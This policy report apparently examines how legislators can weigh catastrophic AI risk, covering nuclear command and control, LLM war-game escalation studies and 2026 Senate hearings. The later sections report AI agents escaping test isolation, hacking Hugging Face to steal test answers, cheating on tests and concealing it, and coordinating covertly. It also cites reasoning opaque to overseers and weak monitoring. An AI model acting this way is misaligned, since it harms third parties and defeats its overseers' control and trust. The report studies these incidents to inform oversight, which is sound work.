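Estimates of catastrophic AI risk lack the kind of historical rate that exists for pandemics. The world had five pandemics between 1918 and 2023, or about one every 20 years. If that rate continues, the chance of at least one in the five-year period that the register uses for non-malicious risks is a little over 20%. Experts can start from that estimate even if they disagree about whether the rate is rising.

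No AI catastrophe has occurred in the four years that ChatGPT has been available. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 53%, four years would still pass without one about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only yearly chances above 53%. Ruling out chances above 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, assuming the risk stays constant while the models change.

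An analyst can instead ask what a catastrophe would require and which of those requirements are already met. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) did this for the most extreme case, in which AI systems take over the world and kill everyone. He compared the characteristics such a system might need with those of current LLMs, and judged that the models fell well short. This method does not produce a probability, and the list of requirements could be wrong. But officials can watch for each missing characteristic, so the list is a first draft of the indicators that McLean said did not exist.

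The committee already had material for such a list. Russell had named long-term planning as the biggest missing piece, and the report named expertise, materials and facilities as the obstacles to a biological attack. The committee could have entered each of these in the register with a test and a date for repeating it. The test for planning might have been whether an agent could finish a week's work without help, and the test for expertise might have been a laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues later ran. Ministers would then have had a reason to reopen the "not likely" rating when a result changed, without waiting for February 2027.

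## AI and nuclear weapons in Congress

Members of Congress have raised three ways AI could increase nuclear danger: a government could let a machine decide whether to launch, AI that detects attacks or advises leaders could mislead the people who decide, and a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Public debate often merges these claims, although evidence for one is seldom evidence for the others.

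| Claim | What exists now | What would have to change | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A machine could have authority to launch | No government has announced giving AI this authority | A government would have to choose to delegate the decision | Laws, orders and the design of command systems |
| AI could mislead leaders | Militaries are adding AI tools to their command systems | People would have to act on a wrong warning or bad advice | Past false alarms, war games, trials with officers |
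| A model could help build a weapon | Models can explain published science, but most results of government tests are secret | The builder would still have to obtain nuclear material | Classified tests and the history of weapons programmes |

### Authority to launch

Only the president can order the United States to use nuclear weapons, and people carry out the order. Keeping people in that role is a choice, because engineers could have connected a sensor to a launch circuit decades ago, without any machine intelligence. The Soviet Union came close in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders, although by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. Benchmark scores are therefore of little use in assessing the danger of a launch without human approval. Legislators need to know what governments have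 decided about human control and how they have built their launch systems.

A government might also delegate the decision to make its threats more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that automated nuclear threats may gain credibility because they reduce human control.

In April 2023 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill, which did not pass, would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that launches nuclear weapons, or selects targets for them, without meaningful human control. The Pentagon already had a policy of keeping a human "in the loop", but a later administration could drop it without congressional approval.

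Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments mentioned this in their summaries of the meeting, but neither defined "control" or offered a way to verify it.

Congress set out its own position the next month in the annual defence act. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* first lists benefits of AI, including more secure communications and early-warning networks, more efficient planning, and better computer models for maintaining existing weapons. It then declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

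Section 1638's principle of human action applies to the step after the president decides. If a faulty AI assessment persuaded a president to order an attack, officers would still carry out the order by hand, which would satisfy the principle. The section also covers checking messages from commanders, which matters if someone fakes an order. But it does not ban spending, require reports to Congress or define human action. The 2023 bill would have been easier to enforce because its ban on spending would have legally bound officials.

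### What Trump and Xi agreed

Lieu and Markey wrote to President Trump on 15 September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington, and asked him to get Xi to commit China to keeping a human in the loop on nuclear weapons. According to IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026), they wrote that the United States "already requires" this, which is stronger than the policy's own wording about what AI "should not" do. They did not accuse China of letting AI launch weapons and gave no details of Chinese systems. Xi had affirmed much the same principle to Biden two years earlier, so they were in effect asking for Xi to reaffirm it to Trump.

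At the Washington meeting, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By 11 November, the plan for the dialogue included sharing methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

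Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. Under the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Under the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which would leave smaller operations to machines. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would be a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

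Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen to issue a written declaration on peace. In the text, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the three leaders affirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, and it sets no timetable for the dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

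Lieu and Markey got less than they asked for. Both governments put the 2024 statement, which was specific to nuclear weapons, in writing. The 2026 agreement is broader but rests on one official's account. Outsiders cannot verify either one, because satellites that can count missile silos cannot show whether the software in a bunker requires a person's approval.

### AI in warning and advice

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) runs the country's nuclear forces and depends on a network of sensors, computers and radios for command, control and communications. Senator Deb Fischer, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on strategic forces, has called this network the fourth leg of the nuclear triad, alongside missiles, submarines and bombers. Much of it is old, and the military is replacing it, so decisions about where to use AI are coming up now.

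General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, testified to Fischer's subcommittee on 26 March 2025. According to the hearing record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), he listed new missiles, cyberattacks and threats to satellites as ways the tools of war were changing, but did not include AI. His written statement said that STRATCOM would use AI to help people make decisions faster, and that the authority would stay with people. He had told a defence intelligence conference the previous October that AI would improve decisions but must never make them.

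The benefit Cotton described is plausible. Warning systems produce far more data than officers can read, and software that sorts it quickly could leave a president more time to think. To judge the claim, senators would need to know how long the analysis takes with and without AI, and how often each method is wrong.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He said in 2019 that he strongly supported military AI but would pause at nuclear command and control. He and the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that studies nuclear weapons, have warned that officers may rely too much on AI and that faster systems may leave less time for judgement. In a 2025 proposal, the federation accepted that better detection could strengthen deterrence. It wanted the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons agency to agree on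 a standard way to assess an AI tool's risks before adopting it.

Cotton expected AI to speed up human decisions, while critics fear that the speed will become a burden, and both could be right. For example, if a missile will land in 20 minutes and analysts need eight minutes to assess the warning, the president has 12 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to two minutes, the president has 18. But if the other side's AI also lets it prepare and launch faster, so that the warning comes ten minutes before impact, the president has only eight. STRATCOM can test how fast its own tools are, but not how an adversary will respond to them.

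Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, raised another concern in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). An algorithm may give commanders a list of options that leaves out a creative way to avoid war, so a person would still choose, but only from that list. Kimball considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, and notes that governments have no agreed definition of the phrase. He wants them to discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation, and to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Moving away from those plans would give leaders more time whether or not anyone uses AI.

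### The false attack of 1979

On 9 November 1979 a training scenario got into the live warning computer, and screens at US command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off. Officers then checked directly with the satellites and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and within minutes concluded that the alarm was false.

The officers could catch the error because the sensors still worked independently of the failed computer. An AI tool that combines all the sensor readings into one assessment might be more accurate on ordinary days, but it could remove this protection if officers no longer saw the separate readings. A committee can ask about this risk without forecasting what AI will be able to do.

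The incident also shows why such a tool would be hard to test. The 1979 computer displayed a simulated attack exactly as it would have displayed a real one. Developers would have to train and test the software on simulated attacks, because no country has suffered a large missile attack.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated this alarm and two others that a faulty computer chip caused in June 1980. They found that officers had conferred about possible threats about 150 times in 18 months, or roughly 100 times a year. Suppose, with invented odds, that officers would mistake one such warning in 10,000 for a real attack. The chance of a mistake would be about 1% a year. If AI removed 90% of the false warnings, but officers came to trust the remaining ones and mistook one in 500 for an attack, the chance would rise to about 2% a year. A test of the software alone would show only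 the drop in false warnings.

Psychologists call this kind of excessive trust automation bias. The best-known person to resist it is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose satellite system reported five American missiles in September 1983. He judged the report false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more. But cases like his are a biased sample, since every known false alarm ended without a launch. Researchers can learn from them which checks worked, but not how often the same checks would fail.

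### Language models in nuclear war games

Researchers have also studied what LLMs do when they play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight imaginary countries, all run by the same model. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The study tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 games.

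GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in 0.13% to 0.21% of their actions, depending on the scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7%. Each game contained hundreds of actions, so even a low percentage can mean nuclear use within a single game. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per game, though these may have been concentrated in a few of the ten games.

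Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, used newer models and a different design. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

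The table counts 14 appearances for each model, since it played both sides of the game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached at least the level of threatening strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 (86%) | 9 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 (79%) | 4 (29%) | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 (64%) | 5 (36%) | 2, both through the accident rule |

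Both sides sent nuclear signals in 95% of the games. That figure includes alerts and threats, so it is not the rate of nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

Each model appeared 14 times, which is too few to rank them reliably. The rough 95% confidence intervals for tactical use overlap widely, at 35% to 87% for GPT-5.2 and 57% to 98% for Claude. The scenario had a clearer effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different stories, so the deadlines alone may not explain the whole change.

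The two studies also do not show that models became more warlike between 2024 and 2026. Rivera and colleagues reported a share of actions, while Payne reported a share of games. Payne's games also began with a crisis between two enemies, whereas the 2024 study included a peaceful start and six other countries.

### From a game to a command centre

A model that used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games would not necessarily recommend them in a real crisis, though a senator who hears the figure may conclude that it would. In both studies the models made the decisions themselves, and they may behave differently as advisers. STRATCOM says it plans to use AI to assist people, who can reject its advice. The games did not measure how often people would reject it.

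The games also reward behaviour that a real crisis might not. Each of Payne's games produced a winner, so a model facing defeat at a deadline had nothing to lose by escalating, whereas a president who loses a disputed territory still has a country to protect. The designers also chose the countries' aims and temperaments. One of Payne's two powers had risk-tolerant leaders, and Rivera and colleagues gave some countries the aim of changing the world order. Rivera and colleagues warned that their results depended on such details and called their study a proof of concept.

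*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple changes to the models' instructions that substantially reduced escalation in a war game adapted from an earlier study. This suggests that a military can make a model's advice less escalatory by choosing its instructions carefully, but also that an official who words a request badly in a crisis might get much more aggressive advice without realising why.

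Payne's tournament also lacked a human baseline, although people use nuclear weapons in war games too. He cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which LLMs were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. That comparison is better evidence that LLMs and people differ, but it used models that developers have long since replaced. By December 2026, the models in Payne's study were no longer the leading ones either.

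The games show that safety training does not make a model avoid nuclear weapons in every setting. They also give the military a reason to test any model before it advises a commander. A more direct test would put officers in a simulated command centre, give half of them an AI adviser, and plant some false warnings and bad recommendations. Researchers could then count how often each group caught the errors. Congress could ask STRATCOM to run such a trial and repeat it whenever the software changes.

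### Help with building a weapon

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Governments have spent years and very large sums on the plants that produce it, and those plants are difficult to hide. Anyone without a plant would have to steal the material or buy it from someone who had stolen it, even with help from an AI model, which can explain physics but cannot supply the material.

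Even before computers were common, lack of knowledge was a weaker barrier to building a nuclear weapon than many people assume. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. After about three years, the laboratory judged that they had produced a credible design. If a small team could do that then, better answers from a chatbot would remove a fairly small obstacle. In a threat model, the chance of success would still be tiny if the chance of obtaining fissile material were tiny.

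The main difference between nuclear weapons and biology is that the nuclear field already has controls over materials, while a biological attacker can order DNA by post and grow more of an organism from a small sample. Mandatory DNA screening would be intended to create a similar control for biology.

AI could matter more to a government that has nuclear plants but too few experts, because it might shorten years of engineering work. It might also help thieves or smugglers plan. A witness who speaks of "nuclear and radiological risk" is combining two dangers with very different obstacles. A radiological device, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, would kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon, but the material it needs is much more widely available. Radiological plans were also the only ones that a model materially improved in the comparison by Amazon's researchers.

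### Evidence that only some people can see

Outsiders cannot easily test whether a model can provide dangerous information about nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design can be classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a government document. A tester needs classified knowledge to grade the model's answers and, as in biology, could not safely publish them.

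The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, works with its laboratories to test AI models for nuclear risk. It has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. Anthropic has published many results on biological risk, along with the thresholds it uses, but it has relied on the NNSA to assess nuclear risk and has not released the findings, so the public does not know how much danger the tests found. The tests did lead to a tool that detects worrying conversations about nuclear technology. The NNSA and Anthropic announced it in August 2025 and reported 96% accuracy in early tests.

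Members of Congress can learn more in classified briefings, which their office entitles them to receive, and staff with the right clearances can read the test results. At the 2025 hearing, Fischer told Cotton that she looked forward to hearing more in the closed session about how STRATCOM was handling delays to new weapons. Members could use such a session to ask the NNSA whether its testers compared the model with published literature, whether they tested it with its safeguards off, and whether the tests covered anything an attacker could do without fissile material.

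Members of Congress do not always read the classified evidence available to them. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies sent Congress a classified assessment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and it was right. The public version of the assessment left out many of the doubts, so people outside government could not see what was missing. Only a handful of senators reportedly read the full classified document before they voted to authorise war.

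The NNSA could safely publish its methods and overall results and let outside scientists with security clearances check the rest, as Anthropic could have done with its 2023 biology study. Congress could require both through the annual defence act, which it used to pass section 1638.

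## The 2026 Senate hearings after AI agents broke into outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. Over the next two months, senators cited the break-in as a reason for federal testing of AI models and for making developers pay for damage their agents cause. The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can carry out a serious cyberattack their developer did not intend, but weak evidence of how often they do so, and even weaker evidence that they could cause a biological or nuclear disaster.

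### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had made them less likely than usual to refuse such work. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test system. According to OpenAI (2026), they reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and took them from its database. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

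Tom's Hardware places the break-in at Hugging Face on the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had done it, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter that the intrusion apparently happened several days before OpenAI knew about it. One Senate transcript that mentions the break-in has a heading dated 30 July, but its file name suggests 30 June. The senator refers to OpenAI's disclosure "last week", which fits the July date.

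Chris Painter, the president of METR, later gave senators a fuller account, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating. Until METR investigated, people had believed that only one or two agents were involved in the attack, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

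Other developers had similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic thought the models had acted recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they did. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar case, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems.

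The escape by OpenAI's agents is more worrying than Anthropic's four cases and should count for more as evidence of AI escaping control. The agents got out of an environment that OpenAI had deliberately closed, whereas better configuration would probably have prevented Anthropic's cases.

### How often it happens

OpenAI concluded that the hacking skills it had seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings". Most biology tests can't be confirmed this way, because nobody can safely check whether success in an exercise carries over to the real task. However, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products, so the break-in shows what the models can do without them, not what the public versions would do.

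About 7% of the agents (700 of 10,000) took part, but this is not the rate at which AI agents attack outsiders, because the agents were exchanging messages and one agent's discovery could draw in hundreds of others. The incident is closer to a single event than to 700 separate ones. To estimate a rate, senators would need to know how many comparable tests ended without a break-in. If five tests went wrong in a year, the rate would be 5% if developers had run 100 tests and 0.05% if they had run 10,000. Incident reports of the kind that California requires from large developers give the number of tests that went wrong but not the number that ended without a break-in.

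The number of incidents is uncertain too. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that heard Painter, worried that many would never become public. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) gave some support for this concern. It reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki for two months, and that six research groups had found at least ten other undisclosed sites where the agents passed messages. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents defying their developers' intentions. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst.

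Comparing two separate searches of the same logs would give an estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose a developer finds 20 incidents and an outside investigator finds 15, with ten on both lists. The investigator found half of the developer's 20, so probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 30. Together they found 25, leaving about five undiscovered. This estimate would be too low if some agents hid their actions well enough to escape both searches.

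### From a break-in to a pathogen

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, described the Hugging Face break-in at a subcommittee hearing on AI and telecommunications on 30 July. In her next sentence she said that "AI can design viruses, toxins, biological weapons" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cantwell Q&A*, 2026). She then mentioned step-by-step instructions for engineering "super bugs", uranium enrichment and the design of nuclear triggers.

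Her witness, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, replied that each of these threats has its own supply chain. A biological attack, he said, requires "a whole host of other things" besides what a model can do, including access to biological agents and a connection to cloud laboratories, where customers run experiments remotely. The committee's press release, *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, quotes Cantwell on the break-in and biological weapons but leaves out this part of the reply. It does link to the full transcript.

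The table divides the route to a biological disaster into steps and lists the evidence that would connect it to the break-in.

| Step | What the break-in shows | Evidence that is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent adopts a harmful goal, or a person gives it one | Agents can go far beyond their task, though these were looking for test answers | Tests of whether agents also exceed their instructions in biological work |
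| The agent designs a dangerous pathogen | Nothing | Government scientists' tests of the same models on harmless substitutes |
| Somebody obtains DNA and other materials | Agents might be able to break into a supplier's systems | Authorised attempts to get harmless orders past suppliers' checks |
| A person or robot makes the organism | Nothing | Laboratory trials with current agents, including in automated laboratories |

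The two dangers are most directly connected at the third step, because suppliers use software to decide which orders to fill. An agent that can break into a well-defended technology company might also be able to interfere with that software, and a DNA supplier could pay testers to check whether it can.

The break-in may also be indirect evidence about the other steps. Agents that can sustain a complicated attack for days may be better at long scientific projects too, and in *ABC-Bench* a model directed a robot that assembled DNA. But the agents Reilly and colleagues tested were poor at choosing experiments. The connection to nuclear weapons is even weaker, because breaking into a computer does not produce uranium or plutonium.

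Cantwell wanted federal agencies and the national laboratories to test frontier models, instead of letting companies certify their own. Her proposal was more cautious than the comparison that led to it, and it did not depend on a link between hacking and pathogens. The testing could also supply much of the evidence in the right-hand column.

### Hawley's case for liability

Josh Hawley had questioned Amodei about his company's investors in 2023. By September 2026 he was chairing a Homeland Security subcommittee and investigating OpenAI. He called the company's handling of the test "reckless". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report on the incident.

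His subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI" on 30 September. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses: Painter; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project. Hawley had also invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

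Hawley was unsure that AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by agents, LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He argued that an agent is a product, and summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". With Chris Murphy, a Democrat, he introduced a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both.

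Under this approach, a court can decide who should pay for a break-in that has already happened without forecasting whether AI will help create pathogens or cause human extinction. Past incidents still matter as evidence, because recklessness depends on what a developer should have foreseen. After July 2026, a company could hardly argue that it had no reason to expect its agents to go outside a test environment.

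Ohm thought existing law could address some of the harm. Victims can sue for negligence or under product-liability law, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI in California, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Criminal hacking laws, however, are hard to apply when nobody told the agent to attack, because they usually require proof of intent. Ohm recommended strict liability where an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The victim would then have to show only that the agent caused the harm, not that the developer was reckless.

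Liability is a weaker remedy for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage. A court could recover at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company much too little reason to prevent the disaster. Liability also gives companies a reason to disclose less, unless the law requires them to report incidents.

### The case for ordinary security

Gaudette told the subcommittee that AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, though not necessarily creating new kinds of attack. He described an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, but failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. He asked for better sharing of information about attacks and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack, because many small utilities lack the staff and money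 to monitor their networks.

Two members of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, had taken a similar view in a letter to OpenAI on 31 July. They asked how to make testing environments more secure and the process more transparent, and wrote that safety, security and innovation "must coexist" (Ogles and Ramirez, 2026).

This position fits the evidence well. The known break-ins were security failures with identifiable victims, and stronger isolation and monitoring would also reduce the danger from human hackers. But the position assumes that defenders will notice an intrusion and can recover from it. Hobbhahn, who called the recent incidents "warning shots", doubted that this would remain true. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI was from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "minus 12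 months", because researchers had already seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before.

### China and the White House

Most Republicans on the subcommittee were closer to President Trump's position than to Hawley's. Joni Ernst wanted stronger safeguards but thought the United States had to keep developing AI, telling the witnesses that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Gary Peters, a Democrat, also feared that slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage. Gallego doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet, would let AI agents run out of control. Kokotajlo argued that slowing American companies would also slow China's most advanced AI.

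These were all predictions about China, and a break-in at an American company cannot confirm or refute them. The objection is strongest against a pause and weaker against liability or closer monitoring of tests, which a company could accept while continuing to develop new models.

The administration's statements changed over the autumn. In July a White House official said only that Trump's technology adviser was monitoring the incident, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). On 29 September, the day before Hawley's hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump described as "morally binding". In early November he said he didn't mind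 guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

Trump seems to have changed his view of the danger more than his preferred remedy, which remained light regulation. One argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can adopt them at once and revise them as models change, while a statute may take years. But there is no penalty for breaking a moral obligation, and Kim thought Congress had to make sure the promises were not "empty declarations".

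Another bill, from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. The two senators were already pressing congressional leaders for a vote two weeks before the hearing (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senators who disagree about the size of the danger could support this bill as a way to measure it.

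### An even chance by the end of 2028

Kokotajlo gave the most specific forecast at the hearing. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to reach superintelligence by having AI do the research that improves AI. AI already writes almost all the code at such companies, and he guessed there was about a 50% chance that they would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. People would then resemble the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on AI-written explanations of what the company was doing. Hobbhahn thought fully automated AI researchers could arrive within two years, but gave no probability.

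Kokotajlo called his figure a personal guess. His record is mixed, because progress in 2025 ran at only 65% to 75% of the pace in his earlier scenario. If he has overestimated the pace by the same proportion again, the 27 months to the end of 2028 become 36 to 42, and the date by which he gives an even chance moves to between autumn 2029 and early 2030. He may already have allowed for this, and the difference is small for a committee deciding whether to legislate.

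The break-in gives little support to the date, since hacking into a company is not research. It is more relevant to what might happen afterwards. According to Kokotajlo, the agents had apparently been given some training to behave as intended and scored reasonably well on tests of this, but they still attacked Hugging Face. If automated researchers had similar faults, they could pass those faults on to the systems they built, and there would be hundreds of times as many of them.

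He recommended much more transparency and a limit on the share of computing power that companies spend on AI research. Both companies are estimated to spend around half of their computing power on it, and he suggested a limit of 10% as an example. That would cut research computing by four-fifths and leave more for customers and safety work. Progress would probably slow by less than four-fifths, because researchers would drop their least useful experiments first.

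### Sanders's briefings and the proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, had raised the danger of agents before the break-in. Citizen Portal's *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), a software-generated summary of a recording, reports that researchers at his April panel considered autonomous agents a greater control risk than chatbots. The July incident fits that warning, but the summary isn't detailed enough to show whether they made a more specific prediction.

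On 16 September Sanders was due to hold a private, one-hour briefing for senators of both parties. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had invited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the break-in. The programme included no speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Cotra could tell senators what the agents had done, but they would have little chance to hear the case against Hinton's and Tegmark's wider concerns.

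That month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with "precursor" traits listed in the bill, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The bill has not become law.

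The list of traits resembles the warning indicators that the House of Lords committee asked for, except that a trait would trigger a ban instead of a review. The law could prohibit useful systems that already exist if the list is too broad, as Reason claims in its headline, or may take effect only once a dangerous system is running if the list is too narrow. The July break-in shows that agents can escape a test, but justifying a ban also requires evidence that a trait leads to something much worse. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, the development Kokotajlo had warned about.

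### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In the break-ins, models did things their developers had not intended, which researchers call misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Its supporting claims included that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known faults was low, and that a severe and pervasive fault was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed.

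In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

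An invented example shows why the reason matters. Suppose experts can only narrow the chance that a model has a dangerous hidden fault to between 1% and 30%, and the chance that the safeguards fail to between 10% and 50%. If the model has a 0.1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the overall risk is at most 0.015% (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.001), and the experts' uncertainty hardly matters. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause one, the risk is between 0.05% and 7.5%, and the experts can no longer call it low, even though only the model's ability has changed. METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026, and a committee should not extend it to their successors.

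### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

An outside reviewer who reads only a company's report has to trust the company's choice of evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, with six days on the premises. Kokotajlo compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

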